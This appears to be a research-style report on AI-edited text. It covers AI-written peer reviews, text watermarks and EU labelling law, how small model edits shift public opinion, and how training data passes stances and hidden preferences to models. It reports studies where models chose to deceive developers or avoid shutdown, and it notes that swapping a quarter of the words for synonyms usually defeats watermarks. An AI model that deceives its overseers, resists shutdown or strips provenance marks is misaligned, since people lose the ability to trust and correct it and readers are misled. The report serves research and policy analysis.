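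If a model only reworded reviewers' opinions, the scores should stay the same. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as fully human and one classed as fully generated. Comparing reviews of the same papers rules out better papers as the reason for higher scores in generated reviews.

The average score was 4.43 in the generated reviews and 4.13 in the human ones, a difference of 0.3 points, although the study's abstract describes it as "a full point". Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives Pangram's averages across all the reviews as about 4.4 and 4.1, so the choice of papers seems to matter little.

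Human and generated reviews also judged papers by different criteria. GPT-4o sorted the strengths and weaknesses that each review named. Human reviews praised clarity 17% of the time, and generated ones did so about a third less often. Human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a lack of clarity. Generated reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84% more likely to mention scalability (whether a method would work on larger problems).

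Reviewers chose whether to use a model, so some of these differences may come from the reviewers rather than the models. Someone who has a chatbot write a review might also have been less demanding if they had written it themselves.

Human review scores also predicted which papers the conference accepted better than AI review scores did. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared them on 8,015 papers that had at least one review of each kind. The AUROC, here the chance that an accepted paper had a higher average score than a rejected one, was 0.82 for human reviews and 0.71 for AI reviews. On papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the difference was smaller, at 0.80 for human reviews and 0.75 for AI reviews. Area chairs knew which reviews the conference's detectors had flagged, so they may have given the scores in those reviews less weight.

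Abdulhai and colleagues compared only reviews at the two extremes, so their results don't show what happens when a model edits a review that a person wrote. Emi looked at edited reviews and found that scores rose with the degree of AI involvement. He concluded that reviewers were handing over their judgement as well as their wording. But he didn't compare reviews of the same paper, and there are other explanations, such as that a reviewer unsure about a paper might give it a gentler score and also want more help with the writing.

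## Watermarks, provenance records and labelling rules

Detectors have to infer a model's involvement from the finished wording, which is one reason two of them disagreed so widely about the same conference reviews. A company that runs a model can instead leave evidence as the model writes. A watermark puts a statistical pattern into the model's word choices, and a provenance record stores information about how a text was produced. Since August 2026, European law has required companies that offer chatbots to mark their output so that software can recognise it.

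### How a green list works

One simple kind of text watermark uses a "green list". Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model picks each token, watermarking software combines a secret key with the preceding token to split the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. The split looks random and changes as the text goes on. The software makes every green token somewhat more likely to be picked.

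Suppose the model has written "The new parking rules are" and could continue equally well with "useful" or "helpful". If only "helpful" is green at this point, the model will usually choose it, and the reader won't notice because either word fits.

Anyone with the key can repeat the splits and count the green tokens. A person who doesn't know the key will pick a green token about half the time. In a human text of T tokens, the number of green ones, G, therefore averages T/2, with a standard deviation of √(T/4). The detector measures how far a text is from that average:

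z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 150 of 200 tokens are green, z is (150 − 100)/√50, or 7.1. A cutoff of 4 would flag only about one in 30,000 human texts by chance, so 7.1 is very strong evidence of the watermark.

### How human words dilute it

Suppose a person replaces half of those 200 tokens. About 75 of the model's remaining 100 tokens are green, and so are about 50 of the person's 100. With 125 green tokens in total, z falls to 3.5, which is below the cutoff even though the model supplied half of the text. The count varies by chance, so about three in ten such texts would still reach the cutoff.

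If the model chose a share w of the tokens, and three-quarters of its choices are green, the expected score is:

z = w√T / 2

The score falls in proportion to the model's share but rises only with the square root of the length.

| Length in tokens | Share the model chose | Expected green tokens | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 150 | 7.1 |
| 200 | 50% | 125 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 50% | 250 | 5.0 |
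| 200 | 10% | 105 | 0.7 |
| 6,400 | 10% | 3,360 | 4.0 |

The detector would usually flag a half-human text of 400 tokens. If the model chose only a tenth of the tokens, the text would need to be nearly 5,000 words long to be flagged as often. Lowering the cutoff to 2.3 would catch most half-human texts of 200 tokens, but it would also flag about one in 100 texts written entirely by humans.

These figures slightly overstate how detectable the watermark is. Each split depends on the preceding token, so replacing one word also changes the split for the next.

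AI polishing also dilutes the pattern, because the model regenerates the whole text but mostly repeats the draft. Where the draft's own word is by far the most likely, a small boost for green tokens rarely changes the model's choice, so that word carries no more of the pattern than if the person had typed it. For a polished text, w is therefore closer to the share of words the model changed than to the share it generated.

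### The watermarks now in use

Software normally uses a random number to choose between words that would work equally well. Claude's watermark instead derives that number from a key and the few preceding words, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Unlike a green list, it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Someone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

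A watermark would create a separate problem if it altered the opinions in a text. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on the content of Claude's text. It also cites a Google DeepMind trial in which users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally, though user ratings are a weak test of whether a text's stance has changed. Still, the words that either kind of watermark favours change from one position to the next, so there is no obvious way for it to shift many texts towards the same opinion.

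OpenAI calls its own watermarking system textGrain. The company's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex* reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, adds that OpenAI had set the detector to a 1% false alarm rate, and that the detector did much worse on mathematics, where a model has less choice of wording.

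In another test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut watermark detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. Swapping every fourth word of a chatbot's draft for a synonym will therefore usually make the watermark undetectable without changing the draft's argument.

Detectors that need no watermark don't solve this problem either. *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two such detectors with six watermarks and found that no method was best throughout. The detectors did better on short texts, and the watermarks did better against an attack that changed individual words.

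### What a watermark shows about polished text

If a check finds Claude's mark in a text, the model was probably involved at some point. Anthropic says the check can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, only the corrections can carry the mark, and there may be too few of them for the check to detect it.

Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, warns that a proofread text can carry a mark, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) lists this as one of the technology's two main limitations. Whether a mark appears depends on the length of the text and how many words Claude changed. Writers who ask for proofreading and get a thorough rewrite are the most likely to end up with an unexpected mark.

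A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The passage may be too short, someone may have edited it, or it may have come from another company's model, which uses a different key. Companies also differ in which text they mark. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, whereas OpenAI is adding one to ChatGPT for users in the European Union and leaving it off by default for developers who build on its models.

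Most readers, such as a resident who doubts a neighbour's letter, can't run the check. Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and similar groups, along with some business customers. OpenAI is starting with approved researchers and expert organisations.

Before the law changed, companies had commercial reasons not to add watermarks. In a survey quoted by Willison (2024), 69% of ChatGPT users expected cheating-detection technology to cause false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. A rule that covers every company in a market removes much of the risk of losing users to rivals.

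### Metadata and records of the writing process

When Claude produces a supported file, such as a PNG image, it adds a signed note called a Content Credential to the file's metadata, the information stored alongside its content. The note records that Claude made or processed the file, and the signature lets software detect tampering.

Plain text has nowhere to store a provenance record. If a manager copies three paragraphs from a Word document into an email, the document's metadata isn't copied with them. Even a file can lose its metadata when someone converts it, saves it again or takes a screenshot.

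Records of the writing process can show wording changes that watermarks and Content Credentials cannot. A word processor's version history can store the resident's letter before and after a chatbot edited it, so it could show that "should" became "could". A keystroke log can also identify the words that a writer accepted from an inline suggestion.

Version histories and keystroke logs can mislead, though. A student who retypes a chatbot's essay by hand produces a log of human typing. These records are also intrusive, because they preserve every sentence the writer deleted.

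The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) lets AI companies optionally log the text their models produce, provided that they store only the output and let users control how long it is kept. Storing only the output protects privacy, but if a model edited someone's letter, the log would contain the edited letter without the draft. Someone checking the log could confirm that a model had produced those words, but could not tell which way it had shifted the argument.

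### What European law requires of AI companies

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market) to mark output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. Article 50(4) requires certain users of those systems to tell readers about AI text they publish.

The code of practice is voluntary, though a company that doesn't sign it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Anthropic counts about 190 signatories. The European Commission published the other main document, its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, on 20 July 2026. The guidelines aren't binding either, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

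Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's briefing dated 3 December, confirms that this transition is over. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

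The marking duty covers mixed-authorship text. Under point 59 of the guidelines, content that combines human and AI material counts as synthetic if an AI system generated or manipulated it, and the Commission sets no minimum share of AI material.

The duty in Article 50(2) doesn't apply where a system only assists with standard editing, or where it doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, for instance through small improvements to grammar, readability and format. An edit is no longer standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent".

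This is a better test of influence than the edit ratio. On a natural reading, changing "should" to "could" in the letter about closing the road isn't standard editing. The exceptions also depend on the edit rather than the product, so the same chatbot may leave a grammar correction unmarked but must mark a rewrite.

The test is less clear for style. Under the Commission's general definition, a material change that affects style is enough to go beyond standard editing, but its list of edits that need marking refers to rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning". A rewrite that makes a complaint sound formal but keeps its demand fits the general definition better than the list.

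### The reversal on translation

Law firms' summaries of the guidelines contradict each other on translation because the Commission changed its position. Covington (2026) summarised the draft of 8 May, which treated an AI translation as a substantive change that needed marking. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* covers the final version and lists translations as exempt. Point 92 of the final text gives AI-generated translations and spellchecking as examples of exempt edits.

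Anthropic watermarks translations because Claude chooses every word of them. A reader with access to the detector could therefore get a positive result for a translation, even though the law doesn't require anyone to mark it.

The exemption helps people who write in one language and publish in another, but translation can change framing too, as when GPT-5 turned "European populations" into "public opinion" in French. A serious mistranslation might count as a substantial alteration and lose the exemption, but a small loss of emphasis like this one probably wouldn't.

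### The 200-token line

Bontcheva and colleagues ask for most kinds of content to be marked with both signed metadata and a watermark. A watermark alone is enough for free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, because such text can't carry metadata.

Signatories have to add that watermark only to text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Current methods often can't watermark shorter text with even basic reliability. Bontcheva and colleagues expect the threshold to fall as the methods improve. They also accept that watermarks in longer free-form text may be unreliable, so for now they let companies restrict the detectors to verified experts.

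The line excludes much of the writing in which people state an opinion, including many social media posts, short comments and brief letters to newspapers. A model can reverse the stance of such a post, as Gemma 3 12B often did with posts against feminism, and the company behind the model would not have to watermark the result.

*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) compared existing watermarking methods with the EU AI Act's requirements that marking be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work across companies' systems). No method met all four. The Act requires companies to meet them only as far as is technically feasible.

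### When a publisher must tell readers

Under Article 50(4), deployers must tell readers that a text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Deployers are people and organisations that use an AI system other than for personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission interprets the duty broadly to include politics, public services, health and the environment, and counts opinions as well as facts. Private correspondence isn't published text, so a letter to the council needs no label.

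Text needs no label if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must examine the substance, which means at least checking the facts. Skimming, a spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system doesn't count.

The exception no longer applies if a chatbot substantially reworks an article after an editor has approved it. The responsible person or organisation must also be easy for the public to identify and contact.

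### Four cases

Suppose a charity publishes an article on its website that argues for closing a road to cars. The table shows how the rules apply to four ways a model might have contributed.

| What the model did | Must the AI company mark the output? | Must the charity label the article? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the spelling | No | Probably not |
| Rewrote the article in a more professional tone | Usually, if it exceeds 200 tokens | Yes, unless it passes a proper review |
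| Drafted the article, which an editor then reviewed | Yes, if it exceeds 200 tokens | No, if the editor examined the substance and someone takes responsibility |
| Offered inline suggestions that the writer accepted | Rarely, since each is very short | In principle, unless the article passes a proper review |

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act exempts standard editing. Article 50(4) doesn't repeat that exception, but correcting "recieve" hardly turns an article into AI-manipulated text. If a model asked to fix the spelling also softens a recommendation, the edit is no longer exempt, but a charity publishing the article may not notice the change. A watermark is unlikely to help, because if the model chose four words in a 400-token article, the expected z-score on a green-list watermark is only 0.1.

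**Tone rewrite.** Making text sound more professional changes its style, so a cautious company would mark the result. Anthropic doesn't have to decide, because it watermarks all the text its supported models generate. The mark, and the label if the charity needs one, would be the same whether the rewrite kept "should" or replaced it with "could".

When an editor reviews a model's draft, the draft carries a hidden watermark, but readers see no label. The editor must check the facts, but the draft can shift the stance or framing without a factual error. An editor who never learns what the charity's campaigner thought before seeing the draft also can't compare the draft with those earlier views.

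A ten-word suggestion is far below the 200-token line, and the guidelines exclude very short outputs, such as single words, from any marking. But accepted suggestions add up, and they made up about half the text of the Indian participants' essays. An article written this way would be mixed content under point 59, even though each suggestion was too short to need a watermark. It is unclear how the 200-token line applies to such an article.

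Letters from residents are a fifth case, and nobody has to label them. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish a letter about their own street is probably acting in a personal capacity and so isn't a deployer. A newspaper that only prints the letter isn't one either, because it had no authority over how the resident used the chatbot. If a hundred residents polish their letters with a chatbot and every letter becomes slightly more favourable to the closure, the newspaper can print them all without a label.

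### The case for the exceptions

If every text written or edited with AI had to carry a label, the label would soon mean very little, and readers would have good reason to ignore it. Many people use AI for small corrections, so the same label would appear on a report with one corrected comma and on a report that nobody had read before publication.

Broad labelling would also fall hardest on people who need help with wording. Someone writing in a second language may run every paragraph through a grammar checker, while a fluent writer with the same opinions doesn't need to. The Commission's list of exempt uses includes tools that help people with disabilities communicate, as long as the tools only transform what the person meant to convey.

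The exception for reviewed text has a different justification. A label warns readers that perhaps no one has vouched for the text. If an editor has examined the substance and a publisher takes responsibility for it, readers have someone to complain to, as they did before language models. The exception also keeps regulators out of newsroom editing decisions.

This reasoning works well for factual errors, which an editor has the skills and duty to find, but less well for stance. If most writers leave AI paragraphs about their own political views unedited, as they did in the British experiment, an outside editor is unlikely to notice a shift in the writer's stance.

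Dropping the exception wouldn't fix this, because a general "AI" label doesn't show a change of stance either. A newspaper could do more by asking contributors who use AI to keep their first draft and compare its conclusions with those of the final version before they submit.

### Rules outside the EU

According to CEPA, a think tank on European policy, China goes further than the EU by requiring both visible and hidden labels. The United States has no federal watermarking requirement. California requires large AI companies to embed information about origin in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text. A mixed text read in two countries can therefore need a visible label in one and no label of any kind in the other.

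Academic publishing can be stricter than European law. Under Article 50(4), people don't have to disclose AI use if they properly review the text and take responsibility for it. ICLR asked its authors and reviewers to disclose AI use as well as take responsibility. Disclosure gives readers more information, but it depends on people being honest about work that others can't easily check.

### How readers respond to labels

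The EU offers publishers a free set of icons built around the letters "AI". One adds the word "generated" for fully AI-generated content, and another adds "modified" for content that AI has partly changed. Bontcheva and colleagues report that people in user tests in several EU countries readily noticed all the designs tested, but those with a written label such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Participants said the explicit wording left less doubt about what AI had done.

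These tests support having separate labels for generated and edited text, but they are much weaker evidence about how people treat labelled text. The code gives no figures, and noticing an icon is different from deciding how far to trust the argument beneath it. The label's stated purpose is to tell readers about AI's role, not whether the content is trustworthy. Readers may still take it as a warning, and an honest writer who labels a faithful paraphrase would then lose credibility for no good reason.

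"Modified" is also a broad category that covers both a corrected verb and a changed recommendation. A task force under the code will look into an interactive layer that shows readers what AI changed. For an opinion piece, that would help most if readers could see the writer's original sentence beside the edited one. Publishers would have to keep the draft, and writers would have to agree to show it.

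## How mixed text reaches readers and later models

Model-edited letters and posts usually reach readers without a label, and some later end up in pretraining corpora. A single edit has little effect on a reader or a model, but people read many posts on the same issue, and models train on far more.

### An opinion model with an editor in it

Tsirtsis and colleagues calculated what many small edits could do to the opinion of a whole population. They started from a mathematical model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, which other researchers have since tested in experiments and on real data. Each person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). At every step, they average the opinion they started with and the opinions in their neighbours' posts:

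new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' posts

The weight λ is the person's stubbornness. If λ is 0.2, the starting opinion counts for 20% and the neighbours' posts for 80%.

In the original model, posts show exactly what the neighbours think. Tsirtsis and colleagues added a language model that edits each post before anyone reads it. In the simplest version, the edit is:

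post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here ν is the language model's neutral point, the opinion it leaves unchanged, and m is the weight on the writer's opinion. If m is 0.9 and ν is 0.7, every post moves a tenth of the way towards 0.7. An opponent's post goes from 0.10 to 0.16, and a strong supporter's post goes from 0.90 to 0.88.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with λ at 0.2. The first edit moves each post by only 0.02, to 0.52. Readers then take a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.52 to get 0.516. Their next posts start from 0.516, and the language model edits those too.

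| Step | Opinion | Post after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.552 |
| Long run | 0.557 | 0.571 |

Opinion stops moving when another round would leave it where it is. Calling that opinion x:

x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1 × 0.7)

This simplifies to 0.28x = 0.156, so x is 0.557. The total shift is 0.057, nearly three times the effect of one edit. Opinion never reaches 0.7, because at every step people also move partway back to their original opinion.

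If everyone is equally stubborn and everyone's posts carry the same total weight, the long-run shift is the average effect of one edit multiplied by:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In this example the factor is 0.8/0.28, or about 2.9. If λ were 0.5, the factor would be 0.91, so the network would slightly reduce the bias. Amplification therefore depends on people being fairly easy to sway.

### Simulations on real networks

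Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the model on parts of the Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus networks. The Twitter network has about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. They replaced the simple formula with curves estimated from Gemma 3 12B's rewrites of real posts, and they let the language model edit only some users' posts.

In one simulation about abortion, 40% of users initially leaned in favour and 60% against. The average opinion stayed against without AI editing, but moved further towards "in favour" as more people used the model. In further simulations that varied how stubborn users were and how evenly they were split, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one edit when 60% of users had their posts edited. The shift was largest when the two sides were nearly equal and the model's edits favoured the smaller one.

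The links between users in the simulation are real, but the researchers made up the users' opinions and stubbornness. The effect compounds because the simulation assumes that everyone who uses the model has every post edited, and that the edits follow the same curve at every step. It also assumes that readers take the edited posts at face value, change their minds a little, and write their next posts from the new opinion. It includes no news events or traditional media that might push opinion the other way.

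Some evidence suggests that readers take edited text at face value. In the British experiment on political writing, people who didn't know about the AI thought the writers held more extreme views than the writers actually held. But a reader can think a neighbour feels strongly about abortion without being persuaded by them. And if part of the measured bias is only tone, that part may not change anyone's opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues say a large study with users of a real platform is needed to test the predictions.

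A platform can also influence how people read a post without changing the post. On X, the "Explain this post" feature uses xAI's model Grok to add context to other users' posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature for 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts and classified the 1,170 claims that Grok produced. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4% opposed it.

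Most of this imbalance came from one of X's four guidelines for the feature, which asked for "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives. Without that guideline, the imbalance was no longer statistically significant. The test covers only one topic and old posts, but it shows that a platform can bias the context with one sentence of instructions. The imbalance was also in the opposite direction to the bias in Gemma's edits, so the two could partly cancel out in a post that passes through both systems.

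### How a frequent stance becomes a default

Because pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word, a stance that is common in the corpus becomes likely in the model's output. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 discussions of closing a street to cars, and 500 of them end in support. If chatbots change another 50 endings from lukewarm to supportive, the next model will be somewhat more likely to end such a discussion in support.

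Models' political stances resemble those in their training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared three families of open models with samples of their training data, measuring support for eight policies, such as a larger welfare state and stricter limits on migration. The correlation between the stances in the data and those of the models averaged 0.88, and it was already strong in most models before post-training.

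This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only eight policies and the pretraining corpora expressed nearly the same stances as one another (an average correlation of 0.96). A model's stances would therefore also resemble those in a corpus it had never trained on. Researchers have to change the training text to test whether it causes a model's stances.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining separate copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, each on one of three collections: news scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of Chinese web text. They gave each copy the same kind of post-training in English, then asked it in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions.

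After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. According to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a companion page to the study, 50% would mean no difference. Training on unscripted state news or web text also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web text answered yes. The version trained on unscripted state news answered that China is a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted news answered no.

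The comparison between the two kinds of state news is the most relevant to mixed text. Because the topics and dates matched, much of the difference probably came from how the articles framed events. But the scripted articles repeated a coordinated message, while polished letters and posts contain many different views with a slight tilt. The articles may also have had an unusually large effect because the model had little other Chinese text to learn from.

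Waight and colleagues also found that a stance can be separated from its source before it reaches a corpus. In a large open collection of Chinese web text, 1.64% of documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media, and only 12% of those documents came from known government or news sites. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, said in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". A chatbot's edit is even harder to trace, since the text appears under the name of a person who wrote much of it.

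### Changing the values in a corpus

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how the training text portrayed AI. About 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and stories, in which an AI either behaved well or misbehaved. The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in situations where an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before post-training.

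| Pretraining text | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

So a small share of a corpus can greatly change a model's default behaviour, even in situations the added documents didn't cover. But the effect was uneven. Stories of good behaviour lowered the rate by more than 30 points on both sets of questions, while stories of misbehaviour raised it by six points on one set and not at all on the other. A tilt in a corpus therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to the model in proportion.

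The documents were also far more concentrated on particular questions than mixed text is. For each question, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents on each side, many of which explained why the AI chose one action over the other. A polished blog post about parking may shift a stance slightly, but it doesn't repeat the argument across thousands of documents.

A bias can also grow if models train on each other's output repeatedly. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), researchers trained a model on synthetic text over several rounds and tested how well it could identify people's occupations from their biographies. The gap between its results for men and women generally widened, and it did so before the model's scores on a general knowledge test fell significantly. A developer who monitored only general ability could miss the change in bias. The gap stayed roughly flat when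 the model was trained on human-written text over repeated rounds. No human contributed to the synthetic text in each new round, so this case is more extreme than edited drafts.

Developers also use models to rewrite training data on purpose. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes "web rephrasing", in which a model rewrites ordinary web pages in clear, well-structured English like Wikipedia's before another model trains on them. If the rewriting shifts a page's stance, as it does with social media posts, the shift enters the training data without a writer having a chance to notice it.

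### Preferences passed on through wording alone

In all these experiments, someone reading the training text could see what a model might learn from it. Other experiments suggest that a model can also pass on a preference through text that never expresses it, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. In the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the same model, trained on those numbers, then named owls as its favourite animal much more often.

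In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether this also works with paraphrases, which makes their experiment the closest to AI polishing. They took 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify small objects. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved dolphins and thought about them all the time, then had it paraphrase the sentences faithfully. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

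The comparison model was another copy, trained on the same sentences as paraphrased by a model with no instruction about animals. This rules out the sentences and the training itself as explanations. The table shows how many percentage points more often the student named the teacher's favourite animal than the comparison model did. For dolphins and eagles, Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences that disparaged the animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures."

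| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Disparaging sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

The disparaging sentences worked about as well as the unrelated ones, and mentioning dolphins doesn't by itself explain the effect. When the model paraphrased the disparaging sentences without any instruction, a student trained on those paraphrases named dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training, a difference that could be chance.

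To keep the meaning fixed, Gisler and colleagues had a second model score every paraphrase for faithfulness and discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. For the unrelated sentences, they also removed paraphrases containing words associated with the animal. A third model rechecked samples of the accepted paraphrases from the dolphin and eagle experiments and rejected only about 1–2% of them. But people did not systematically rate the paraphrases for faithfulness, so some small differences in meaning could have survived.

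If this happens with ordinary polishing, checking the stance of each text would not be enough. A faithful paraphrase of the letter about closing the road would pass such a check but could still carry something from the model that wrote it.

But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and the experiment differed greatly from ordinary polishing. The same model was both teacher and student. The teacher had an explicit instruction to fill its answers with love for the animal, whereas a chatbot's lean on gun control comes from its training. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that such naturally occurring biases may transfer differently from planted ones. Another model had written the original sentences, and nobody edited the paraphrases afterwards. The student trained on the same 10,000 paraphrases ten times, with no other text mixed in.

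### How wording could carry a preference

A language model represents the text it has read as long lists of numbers. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these can push the model towards a particular mood or topic. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector. The instruction makes the model write about cats, but it also slightly changes which words or numbers the model picks when the subject is unrelated to cats.

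A student trained to imitate those choices adjusts its internal numbers, largely by learning a similar vector, according to Blank and colleagues. Because the student is a copy of the same model, that vector also makes it start to prefer cats.

They tested this mainly with number sequences. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote, its output no longer passed on the preference. Undoing the change along the matching vector in a trained student removed more than half of its preference. They report that the explanation also holds for paraphrases. The explanation could also account for why results varied between animals, because vectors for some animals barely changed the model's preferences, and students didn't pick up those preferences.

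The explanation predicts weak transfer between different models, which represent the same idea with different numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer between different models occurred but was usually much weaker. They used number sequences and small open models, and counted how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every comparison student. The first four rows of the table are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

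| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting values, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting values, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting values and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different family | 14% | 2.5 |

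"Starting values" are the random numbers inside a model before any training. A company that trains its next model from scratch normally uses new starting values, even if the model keeps the old name. A new model trained on text that its predecessor polished would then be closer to the cases in the lower rows than to the one in the first row.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between larger models. After training on a million number sequences generated by a Qwen model that preferred cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. The paper also cites research in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose. Gisler and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of that research, the prose still contained associations with the trait despite filtering, so the preferences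 may have passed partly through the meaning of the text.

Researchers also disagree about which kinds of training allow the effect. Blank and colleagues saw it only when they trained a small add-on to the model and left the rest unchanged, a common way to save computing power. If this held generally, pretraining would not produce the effect, because it changes the whole model. But Tang and colleagues found the effect when they retrained a whole Pythia model. That model is tiny by current standards, and neither result shows what happens when a large model learns from a web-sized corpus.

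### What could weaken the effect

**Human text dilutes edited text.** If a quarter of the posts on an issue are edited, and each edit shifts the stance by 0.02, the average stance moves by only 0.005. The amount of dilution depends on the share of edited text on that particular topic, which can be much higher than the share in the whole corpus. In the Chinese web text, 1.64% of all documents matched state media, but the share reached almost 24% among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions. Dilution also shrinks a shift without removing it, because unedited human text doesn't lean the other way to compensate.

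**Filtering helps with some kinds of text.** Removing discussion of AI, which a developer can find with a list of keywords, made the models in Tice and colleagues' experiment choose bad actions less often. Lightly edited text is harder to filter because it has no such keywords and detectors miss much of it. Ceron and colleagues found that more heavily filtered corpora leaned the same way politically as less filtered ones, though the strength of some stances differed.

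Preferences that readers can't see may still be detectable. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) built a program called SALVE that searches for an instruction that would explain a dataset. It identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts from number sequences generated by models that preferred a particular animal. It also worked on data mixed with unrelated material, as long as the mixture still changed a student model's behaviour. These results don't show whether SALVE could find a faint political lean in text that several chatbots and millions of people produced together.

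**Later tuning can override what a model learned in pretraining.** After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful and harmless, models that had read about well-behaved AI still did better than those trained on ordinary web text, choosing the bad action 9% of the time compared with 34%. But the models that had read about misbehaving AI also chose the bad action less often than the ordinary ones, which reversed the original effect. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour may have made it easier for post-training to suppress. Tuning can also strengthen a political lean. In one set of post-training data that Ceron and colleagues examined, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about six to one, compared with about two to one in pretraining data.

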